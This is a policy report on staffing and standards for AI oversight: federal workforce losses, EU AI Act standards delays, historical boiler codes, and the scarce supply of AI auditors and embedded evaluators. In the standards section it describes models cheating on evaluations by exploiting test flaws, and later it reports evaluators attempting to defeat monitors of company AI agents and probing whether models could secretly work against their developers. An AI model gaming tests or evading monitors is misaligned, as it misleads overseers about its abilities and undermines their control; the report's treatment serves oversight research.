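Federal agencies lost staff much faster than they replaced them in 2025, when the Trump administration offered incentives to resign, dismissed recent recruits and froze most hiring. At 22 large agencies, about 378,000 people left and 127,000 joined, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, lost 23.4% of its workforce and hired the equivalent of 8.2%. If it kept losing 23.4% of its staff and hiring 3,698 people each year, as it did in 2025, its workforce would eventually shrink to about 15,800, roughly a third of its 2025 average. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because many of the departures came from one-time offers.

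Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reports 19,519 departures from computing, data and telecommunications jobs and a net loss of 17,228, so agencies hired only about 2,300 replacements. Only about 450 of those who left were laid off. Most of the others retired, resigned or accepted the government's offer to leave, although many said that toxic workplaces or threats of dismissal had pushed them out.

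The government also lost 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology or health, 14% of all such staff, according to a *Science* magazine analysis excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026). They left at about the same rate as federal employees as a whole. The shortage grew mainly because so few people replaced them. At 14 research agencies, 11 people left for every one who joined. At NIST, CAISI's parent institute, more than 700 people left and the workforce shrank by 17% (Zhang, *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, 2026).

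Federal employees usually spend their first year or two on probation, when they are easier to dismiss. In 2025, 19% of probationary employees left the agencies that GAO studied, compared with about 15% of all employees, according to Federal News Network's *Federal workforce losses had steeper impact on probationary employees* (2026). A judge later ruled that the government's personnel office had acted unlawfully by directing agencies to dismiss probationary staff en masse. A new testing unit is vulnerable to mass dismissals of this kind because most of its employees may be on probation at once.

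By spring 2026 the government was recruiting again, and its personnel chief, Scott Kupor, expected more people to join than leave that year, according to The Straits Times' *A year after DOGE, Trump administration is quietly hiring again*. Agencies also began to replace people who had taken the resignation offer. MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds* reported that the new employees entered an average of 1.4 grades lower and that about 63% had never worked for the federal government. Agencies can therefore restore their headcount well before they regain the experience they lost.

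### Two-year terms

The US Tech Force, the government's main new scheme for technical recruits, aims to hire about 1,000 people for two years each. It launched in late 2025 and had received 6,000 applications by February. The first recruit started work in May, according to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should similarly recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. He said the unit needed more money to do so because these people could easily earn more in private companies.

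Kupor argued that young people think about their careers in short steps and care less about stability than about learning and advancement. FedScoop's *Two-year Tech Force stints are aimed at young people’s approach to work* compared this with a Deloitte survey of more than 23,000 young people, in which stability was among the top three career goals. Both could be true of different people. The 6,000 applications show that many people are willing to apply, but they don't show how many of the applicants could test an advanced model.

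Short terms suit AI testing in one respect, because someone who has just left a developer knows how its current models work, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly. But a team made up entirely of two-year recruits would keep losing the people who know how its tests were built. Short terms probably work best alongside a permanent core of staff who can train newcomers and maintain the tests. Tech Force members may choose to stay on, and those who do could form part of that core.

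### Air traffic controllers

Extra funding can take years to produce qualified staff when recruits need long training, as in American air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration sends most recruits to its academy for a few months. They then train at a control tower or radar centre until they can handle each position there without supervision. Full certification usually takes two to three years, and longer at some busy sites.

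Many recruits never become certified. In 2025 the transport secretary put the FAA academy's failure rate at more than 30%, and others fail later. If 30 of every 100 recruits fail at the academy and a fifth of the remaining 70 fail at their first site, only 56 become certified. At that rate, the FAA would have to recruit about 179 people to gain 100 controllers, some three years before it needs them. It would need still more recruits to replace controllers who retire, which they must normally do at age 56.

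Certified controllers also do much of the training, so a short-staffed tower has to give up some of their time now to get more staff later. The FAA can add classrooms faster than it can add experienced instructors.

Interruptions to hiring have lasting effects for the same reason. Budget cuts halted the FAA's recruitment of air traffic controllers in 2013, and the pandemic closed its academy for months in 2020. A National Academies committee reported in 2025 that between 2013 and 2023 the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers it needed according to its own staffing model. Later budgets could not quickly make up the shortfall.

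In 2025 the government raised starting pay for trainee air traffic controllers by 30% and offered bonuses to controllers who kept working after they became eligible to retire. Higher trainee pay may attract more applicants quickly, but it adds no certified controllers for two or three years. The retention bonus can help immediately because those who stay are already trained.

AI testers need no licence, and an experienced engineer may be useful within weeks, so the delay after hiring should be much shorter than in licensed professions. But they too learn from a few experienced colleagues, and they may need retraining as models change. If an AI testing body gets extra money, spending it on keeping its best testers is likely to produce results sooner than hiring the same number of beginners.

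### Staff who judge former or future employers

Higher pay, secondments and fellowships can all attract people whom an ordinary civil-service post would not. They carry different risks to the testers' independence.

Special pay is the simplest option because the government pays the tester's whole salary. It costs more and may cause resentment among colleagues on the ordinary pay scale, but it gives no company leverage over the tester. It also reduces the temptation to leave, but can't eliminate that temptation when companies pay several times as much.

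In a secondment, an employee works for the government for a limited time and then returns to the original employer. An employee seconded from an AI developer to test models might have to judge one built by past and future colleagues. The employee could help set up test equipment or explain how a model works at less risk, because other people would still judge the result. American agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits for up to four years under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but the act does not cover ordinary companies. The Commission can borrow experts from national governments, which avoids most commercial conflicts but takes people from authorities that may also be short of experts.

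Fellowships let a third party pay for a specialist's time in government. They can start quickly and cost the agency little, but the funder may have interests of its own. In 2023 *Politico* reported criticism of AI fellows in Congress whose programme received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing each fellow's funder and duties doesn't remove such a conflict, but it lets outsiders judge it.

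Evidence from other fields suggests that the prospect of future jobs can influence officials' decisions, though not always in companies' favour. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases. They may have wanted to show future employers their skill.

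An AI tester could have a motive to be strict or to favour the developer. Finding a serious flaw that everyone else missed advertises the tester's skill. But a vague judgement that a model's safeguards are "adequate" leaves more room for favouritism, because few outsiders could show that it was wrong. Conflicts of interest therefore matter most where a test has no clear pass mark, or where one person can soften the conclusion without leaving a record.

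A body can reduce the risk by keeping former employees away from their old company's models for a fixed period. The same rule can apply to anyone negotiating a job with a developer. But if a team of 12 specialists has four from each of three developers, only eight can work on any one of those developers' models. Eight may be enough for most tests, but not for a test that only the four excluded specialists know how to run.

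## Writing technical standards in time

Testers have less room to favour a company when a test has an agreed method and a clear pass mark. Technical standards can provide both. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards to turn its broad requirements for high-risk systems into criteria engineers can check. By late October 2026, only one of these standards was in place, and the standards bodies were still working on the rest.

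### From request to citation

A harmonised standard goes through six stages:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write standards for particular legal requirements and sets a deadline.
2. A technical committee drafts them. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry, when anyone can comment through a national standards body.
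4. The 34 national bodies vote on the revised text.
5. The Commission assesses whether the standard covers what the law requires.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they cannot vote and do not draft the text. The Commission assesses a finished standard against a checklist, which requires, for example, that the standard leave no room for arbitrary choices and that other people be able to reproduce its tests. The checklist also calls for requirements on the product rather than on the company's competence or resources, yet the only AI standard cited so far covers how a company organises its work.

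The Commission can restrict or withdraw a standard's citation if the European Parliament or a member state objects that the standard falls short of the law.

### What citation changes for a company

A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply only once the Commission has cited that standard. CEN and CENELEC published the first AI standard, EN 18286, in July 2026, but until October a company that followed it had no more legal protection than one that used its own method.

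The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that EN 18286 addresses Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. Article 17 covers how a company organises its design work, testing and incident reporting. A company could follow the standard fully and still sell a CV-sorting tool that makes too many mistakes, because accuracy comes under a different article.

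Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company can comply with the Act without one. But it then has to decide what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy, choose the tests, write down its reasons and accept the risk that an authority will disagree. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to do this, while a small one may have neither. The maker of a biometric system, such as face recognition, can carry out its own assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system.

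### How the deadlines slipped

The Commission tried to start early. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*, it circulated a draft request on 20 May 2022, hoping to have standards ready when the Act began to apply, which it then expected around the start of 2025. The formal request came a year later, with a deadline of April 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC said the work would continue into 2026, Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and moved the deadline to August, which the standards bodies also missed.

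In late 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure for the most delayed drafts. A smaller group would finish the drafting, and public enquiry would become the last step before publication. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reported that several committee members thought this would undermine consensus and do serious harm. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and planned to publish the standards by the end of 2026.

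EN 18286, which was already ahead, finished before any of the fast-tracked drafts, which covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias. It had reached public enquiry around the end of October 2025, overtaking another draft that was agreed but had to wait a few weeks for its ballot to open, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* gives the date), and the citation took effect on 14 October. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

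| Work on EN 18286 | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | May 2023 | October 2025 | 29 |
| Enquiry, revision and adoption | October 2025 | July 2026 | 8.5 |
| Assessment and citation | July 2026 | October 2026 | 3 |

Drafting took about 70% of the time, so skipping a vote at the end could save only a small part of the total. The Commission's assessment took three months at most, so a faster one would have made little difference.

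The original deadline was also unrealistic. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The AI request had allowed 23 months, about a third of the current average. EN 18286 missed its deadline but was still much faster than usual, taking about 41 months from request to citation. The six-year average may count from a different starting point, but a planner who had used it in 2023 would have expected most of the standards around 2029.

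The remaining standards cover risk management, data quality and bias, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. These topics include most of what a buyer or job applicant would want to know about a high-risk system.

### The new dates in Regulation 2026/1744

The EU responded by delaying the high-risk rules. On 29 May 2026 the Council and the Parliament adopted Regulation 2026/1744, based on the Commission's November 2025 proposal. For systems with a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

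The law came nine weeks before the original date, so a careful company had to prepare for August 2026 without knowing whether it would need to. The new dates do not depend on the standards being ready. The Commission's proposal would have allowed the rules to start earlier, six months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, or twelve months after for AI in regulated products.

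The sixteen extra months give less time than they seem to, because EN 18286 took about 350 days from the start of public enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft must enter enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027. Companies would then have no time to apply it before the rules started. To give them the six months in the original proposal, the draft would have had to enter enquiry by mid-June 2026. The shortened procedure might save some of this time, and standards for AI in regulated products have eight more months.

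### Why drafting takes so long

People disagree about why drafting took so long, and each explanation suggests a different remedy.

Changes to the law were a more serious problem for the standards than a late start. The committee responsible, JTC 21, existed two years before the formal request. According to the European Commission's amended request, the 2023 version was based on the proposal for the Act. Legislators did not publish the final text until July 2024, and the Commission took another 11 months to update its request. An earlier request might only have given the committee more to rewrite.

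Another explanation is a shortage of expert time. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the people who write standards. Many are paid by their employers for this work, while others rely on grants. The Commission acknowledged that groups representing consumers, workers and small firms find the long process costly. Yet CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the latest drafts by using a smaller group, which suggests that they saw reaching agreement as a bigger problem than finding writers.

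The standards are also horizontal, meaning they must work across many industries, so the same document may apply to exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery. A requirement general enough for both may be too vague to follow, while a precise one will probably suit only one of them. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, its main complaints included their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Separate standards for each industry would avoid part of this problem but need more committees.

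Critics of industry influence point to the membership of JTC 21. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies (54) or consultancies (24), and 9% from civil society (Euronews, 2025). In reply, the Commission cited a committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

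Both could be right. If the survey counted the 24 consultants as independents, the non-company share would be 89 out of 143, or 62%. Whether consultants are independent depends on who their clients are, and the committee does not publish that information. But a large industry presence would not by itself explain the delay. Companies that want legal certainty have reason to finish quickly, even if others prefer to wait. Someone from an organisation for small businesses, not from a large AI company, leads the working group that handled the quality management standard.

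The last explanation is that nobody knows how to write some of the requirements. Suppose a CV-sorting tool considers 100 men, 50 of them qualified, and 100 women, 20 of them qualified. In both groups it selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. That makes 45 men (40 qualified and 5 unqualified) and 24 women (16 qualified and 8 unqualified). The error rates are the same for both groups, but women are selected about half as often as men. A standard on bias has to specify whether error rates or selection rates matter, or how to weigh them.

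More research cannot settle that choice, because the choice is about what fairness requires. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) warned that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that fundamental rights might be a new challenge for standards that had mostly dealt with product safety.

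The order in which the drafts progressed is some evidence for this last explanation. They all started equally late and had the same committee. The quality management standard was finished first, and companies have used such standards in other industries since the 1980s. The drafts on trustworthiness, datasets and bias fell furthest behind. Even quality management needed new work, because the Commission rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It found that the standard's concept of risk differed from that of the Act, which is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. But a shortage of experts in statistics or discrimination law could also have produced this order.

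### Whether missing standards justified the postponement

Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not reasonably comply with rules that nobody had explained. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted both standards and official guidance before the rules applied. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, also supported tying the rules' start dates to the standards. The Commission's staff conceded that compliance could cost more than €10,000 per company, the maximum the Commission had estimated when it proposed the Act.

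Opponents of revising the timeline could reply that the Act never made standards a condition for compliance. Niestadt reports that nonprofits and citizens disputed the need for a revision, while small and medium-sized companies mostly asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

The case for delay is strongest for requirements such as those on bias, where two honest companies could reach opposite results and neither could know which one an authority would accept. It is weaker for duties such as keeping logs or writing instructions, which a competent company can probably carry out in several acceptable ways. The EU could have applied those duties first, though companies would then have had to prepare for several start dates.

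### The Ombudsman's request for transparency

Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the European Ombudsman that the public could not see how JTC 21 worked. The committee does not publish its minutes or its members' employers, and its code of conduct restricts what members can reveal about who said what. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025.

The legal dispute concerns when a standard becomes part of EU law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public must have access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this applies only after a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also refused to apply its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the standards committee, because they would exclude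 people who work for AI providers and whose expertise the committee needs.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the court had not decided whether the public might also have a right to minutes and participant lists. In the letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but she cannot compel it to act.

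JTC 21 is already more open than most standards committees. It has a public website and a newsletter, the *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Publishing the names of members' employers would probably take little time and would settle the argument over who sits on the committee. Publishing minutes could have a larger effect, since members might become more cautious in meetings and negotiate elsewhere. But more openness could also save time if objections came up during drafting instead of at the public enquiry.

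### Why tests for advanced models are hard to standardise

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them, but there is no harmonised standard for these evaluations. Even a measurement that looks simple can depend heavily on choices that testers have not agreed on.

In June 2026 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours at 50% reliability, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it exploits a flaw in the test to get credit without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to about 21 months of progress at UK AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months.

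An invented example shows how a scoring rule can make so much difference. A model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 45, fails in 35 and cheats in 20. Each time the task length doubles, honest successes fall by five, failures rise by five and cheated attempts stay at 20.

| How to score cheating | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
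| As failure | 45 / 100 = 45% | 8 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 45 / 80 = 56% | 32 hours |
| As success | 65 / 100 = 65% | 128 hours |

The success rates differ by only 20 percentage points, but the time horizons differ by a factor of 16 because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. A small change in the score therefore causes a large change in the task length at which the success rate is 50%.

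None of these rules is right for every purpose. Someone who wants to know how much work the model can reliably do should count cheating as failure. But that rule may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. In a test of hacking ability, breaking into the scoring system could be evidence of the skill that worries the testers. If nobody sets the rule in advance, a developer can choose the high figure for advertising and the low one for a safety report.

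Test results also depend on the number of attempts, the tools available to the model, the money spent on each run and whether the model's safeguards are on. Publishing the tasks so that others can reproduce the test, as the Commission's checklist would require, lets developers train their models on them. A committee that took as long as the one behind EN 18286 would have to choose tasks for models more than three years in the future.

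A standard for reporting results would be easier to write and would last longer than a fixed set of tasks. It could require testers to publish the number of cheated attempts, the result under each scoring rule and the budget for each run. This would make two teams' results comparable, but it would not set how capable a model may be before someone has to act.

### Substitutes for a harmonised standard

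The EU has other ways to tell companies what compliance involves, and most of them are faster.

| Document | Who writes it | Presumption of compliance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | Yes, after citation | One cited by late October 2026 |
| Common specifications | The Commission | Yes | No plans as of February 2026 |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts | No | Published in July 2025 |
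| Guidelines | The Commission | No | Issued for some duties |

The Code of Practice was written much faster, through a different procedure. Independent experts led the drafting and consulted hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups, but they did not need a vote of national standards bodies. They finished in about ten months, which was two months late but a few weeks before the duties for model providers began. Most large Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

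Part of that speed came from leaving the hardest questions to the companies. Under the code, a provider of an advanced model writes its own safety framework, sets the risk levels at which it will act and chooses suitable tests. This lets methods improve without a new code, but two signatories can measure the same risk in ways that nobody can compare. The code therefore guides providers as a standard would, but it does not provide an agreed test. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

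Common specifications are the closest substitute for harmonised standards, because they carry the same presumption of conformity. The Act lets the Commission write them if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline and the Commission does not expect a suitable standard within a reasonable time. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It valued the consensus that a committee can produce, and it would also have had to find the staff. About a dozen officials took part in its review of the draft standards in 2025, and writing specifications would take much more work than commenting on drafts. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would clarify when it can write common specifications.

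Guidelines are the easiest to produce. Insider.gr reported that the Commission issued guidelines on the Act's transparency rules in July 2026, shortly before the rules applied, and accepted a separate code of practice as a way to show compliance with the duty to label AI-generated content. These duties are fairly simple. The duty to avoid bias is more contested, and writing guidelines for it would require the same choice between methods that has delayed the standard. Guidelines would also not bind a court, so a company that followed them could still lose a case.

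For high-risk systems, guidelines could cover simpler duties now, and common specifications could cover any requirement whose draft standard has not entered enquiry by early 2027. That would limit the damage from further delay, but the Commission would have to start writing the specifications before it knew whether it needed them.

### Boiler codes in the United States

Steam boilers posed a similar problem for American lawmakers. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Another boiler exploded at a factory in nearby Lynn in late 1906. In 1907 the state passed a law creating a Board of Boiler Rules, whose members represented boiler makers, users, insurers and operating engineers as well as the state. The board wrote its first rules, which had legal force, within about a year.

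Ohio adopted similar rules in 1911. Manufacturers that sold boilers across the country now had reason to fear that every state would set different rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers formed a committee that year to write a uniform code, held public hearings on its draft in 1914 and issued the code early in 1915. States then adopted it into their own laws.

The national code therefore came nearly eight years after the Massachusetts law, a longer wait than for EN 18286. But Massachusetts made its own rules without waiting for the engineers to agree on a national code. Its small board did what the Commission could do with common specifications. The threat of conflicting state rules then gave manufacturers a reason to support a shared code.

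Engineers also knew how to calculate a safe limit. The 1915 code set the maximum pressure in a boiler's shell with a formula:

maximum pressure = (strength of the steel × plate thickness × joint efficiency) / (radius × safety factor)

Joint efficiency is the strength of a riveted seam as a share of the strength of the solid plate. For steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, plates half an inch thick, a joint efficiency of 85%, a radius of 30 inches and a safety factor of 5, the limit is:

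(55,000 × 0.5 × 0.85) / (30 × 5) ≈ 156 pounds per square inch

The boiler should burst at about 780 pounds per square inch, five times the limit. That margin covers ordinary flaws in materials and workmanship. The margin would be of little use if two competent engineers could test the same plate and get strengths that differed 24-fold, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades, partly because of the codes, but also because steel and construction improved and insurers had been inspecting boilers since the 1860s. When Massachusetts wrote its rules, it could use what those inspectors had learned over decades. AI regulators have comparable experience with quality management and record-keeping, so a small board could probably write usable rules for these within a year. A board could set limits for tests of dangerous capabilities just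 as quickly, but it would not know how much safety margin they left.

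## Finding enough qualified testers, auditors and certifiers

Few people can check AI systems the way insurers' inspectors checked boilers, and new laws and company promises will soon require more of them.

Testers, auditors and certifiers do different work. A tester tries to find out what a model can do. An auditor checks whether a company follows the law or its own safety rules, and may never run the model. A certifier decides whether a product meets the legal requirements for sale. An organisation that is good at one of these jobs may be unable to do the others, so a single count of "assessors" can overstate the supply of each.

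### What limits the number of assessors

Competence is hard to prove in a new field. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, called for auditors with "demonstrated competence", including experience employing experts in the safety of advanced models. A new firm may struggle to show that experience before it has won any work. An established audit firm would have to recruit from the few hundred specialists counted earlier.

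Independence rules exclude some of the firms that remain. The same text let a developer pay its auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result. Neither could have a financial interest in the other. Large consultancies can assemble a team quickly, but many also sell developers' products or build on them. If a law excludes all of those that do, small nonprofits will have to do most of the work.

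Developers control how much access assessors get, and they have reasons to limit it even when they have nothing to hide. Each outsider who holds copies of internal documents gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed METR's systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An assessor with 30 employees needs much of the same protection as one with 300, so security takes a larger share of the smaller assessor's budget.

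The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless their government accepts the liability. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and AI certification has almost none, so they may charge a small notified body more than it can afford or refuse to cover it.

In accreditation, a national body checks an assessor's staff and methods. This protects customers from incompetent assessors but adds another queue, and the accreditation body needs qualified people too. An assessor can become a notified body under the AI Act without accreditation if it documents its competence in another way. The Commission and other member states then have two months to object instead of two weeks.

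### New duties from 2026 to 2029

| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | Companies that signed the White House accord | Have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety controls (voluntary) |
| 2 December 2027 | Makers of some biometric systems in the EU | Obtain a certificate from a notified body |
| 1 January 2028 | Large AI developers covered by Illinois law | Hire an independent auditor every year |
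| 1 January 2028 | California's Government Operations Agency | Publish criteria for approving expert auditors |
| 2 August 2028 | Makers of high-risk AI in regulated products in the EU | Pass the product's outside assessment, now including the AI rules |
| 1 January 2029 | AI auditors in California | Register before selling or carrying out certain audits |

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires an annual audit of a developer's compliance and an assessment of its internal controls. A company that grows large enough to be covered after the start date has 90 days to hire an auditor. The earlier text applied to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, probably about a dozen companies at most. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer could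 make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their notes.

This audit mainly checks whether a developer does what the law and its own published safety framework require. A developer with a lenient framework could pass, and the auditor would not need to repeat the developer's tests of dangerous capabilities. That makes the work easier for ordinary audit firms, but a clean audit is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

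California's SB 813 creates the designation "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise. The state agency must consider their technical staff, methods and conflicts of interest. But the law does not require any AI company to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), so demand will have to come from elsewhere, such as customers, insurers or a later law.

A companion law, AB 1405, will set up a public registry and bar unregistered auditors from offering audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier versions barred them from auditing a former employer for 12 months and from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The looser rule leaves more people available for the work but makes audits somewhat less independent. Licensed accountants can skip some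 of the registry's requirements, which may help large accounting firms enter the market.

Illinois developers will choose their first auditors without California's criteria or the registry to guide them, because the first Illinois audits could start on the day the criteria are due and the registry comes a year later. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether California should require evaluators inside AI companies and define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

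The White House accord commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to an outside check on whether their controls work. A committee of each company's board would receive the results and make sure managers fix the problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits.

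### How many evaluators there are

Only a few small groups, mostly nonprofits, evaluate the most advanced models from outside, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR had 20 employees in early 2024, when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* described it as the only safety-testing organisation to have worked with leading AI companies.

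Hiring is now a bigger problem for METR than money. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, enough to pay about 156 people for a year at the $454,000 estimated earlier for each CAISI employee. But its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

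From January to early November 2026, METR listed eight assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI. Two were evaluations of new models before release, four were reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and two were attempts to defeat the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents. One person spent three weeks on the monitoring test at Anthropic, and two people spent three weeks on the one at OpenAI. Both tests uncovered new vulnerabilities, so even one or two people with good access can be useful, though they can't show that there was nothing else to find.

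### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a company temporarily and can see how it trains and monitors its models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring them in with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.

By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can ask it to remove information in only a few narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's design, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

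Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people could not audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time trying to keep up with its documents. He noted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. His argument is strong against any claim that the six have checked everything, but weaker against the arrangement itself, because auditors in most fields look at samples.

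OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, two person-years in total, to examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it cannot publicly disclose its findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.

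These are serious assessments, but the evaluators have far less access than employees do, as Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also considered the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman pledged.

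At OpenAI, access seems to be a tighter limit than staffing, and more evaluators would not fix a narrow agreement. METR's hiring problem, however, limits how many companies could get a team like Anthropic's. If all six signatories of the accord wanted one, they would need 36 people, or 6% of McAleese's estimate of technical AI safety staff worldwide. Companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. If the ban applied to individuals, each company would need its own team. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could no longer work at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

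### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, before METR. Faculty is part of the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic is paying for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture has far more staff than any of the nonprofit evaluators, so excluding it under that rule would remove one of the few quick ways to increase the supply of evaluators.

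Evaluators also negotiate from a weak position. Reuters found that some contracts prevent them from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Readers can need information that a company considers a trade secret in order to judge a risk. Without common rules, an evaluator that insists on better terms may lose the work to one that doesn't.

More auditors would shorten queues, but competition between them could also make it easier for AI developers to find a lenient one. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compared AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a competitor if they disliked the rating. The agencies had government approval, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to matter.

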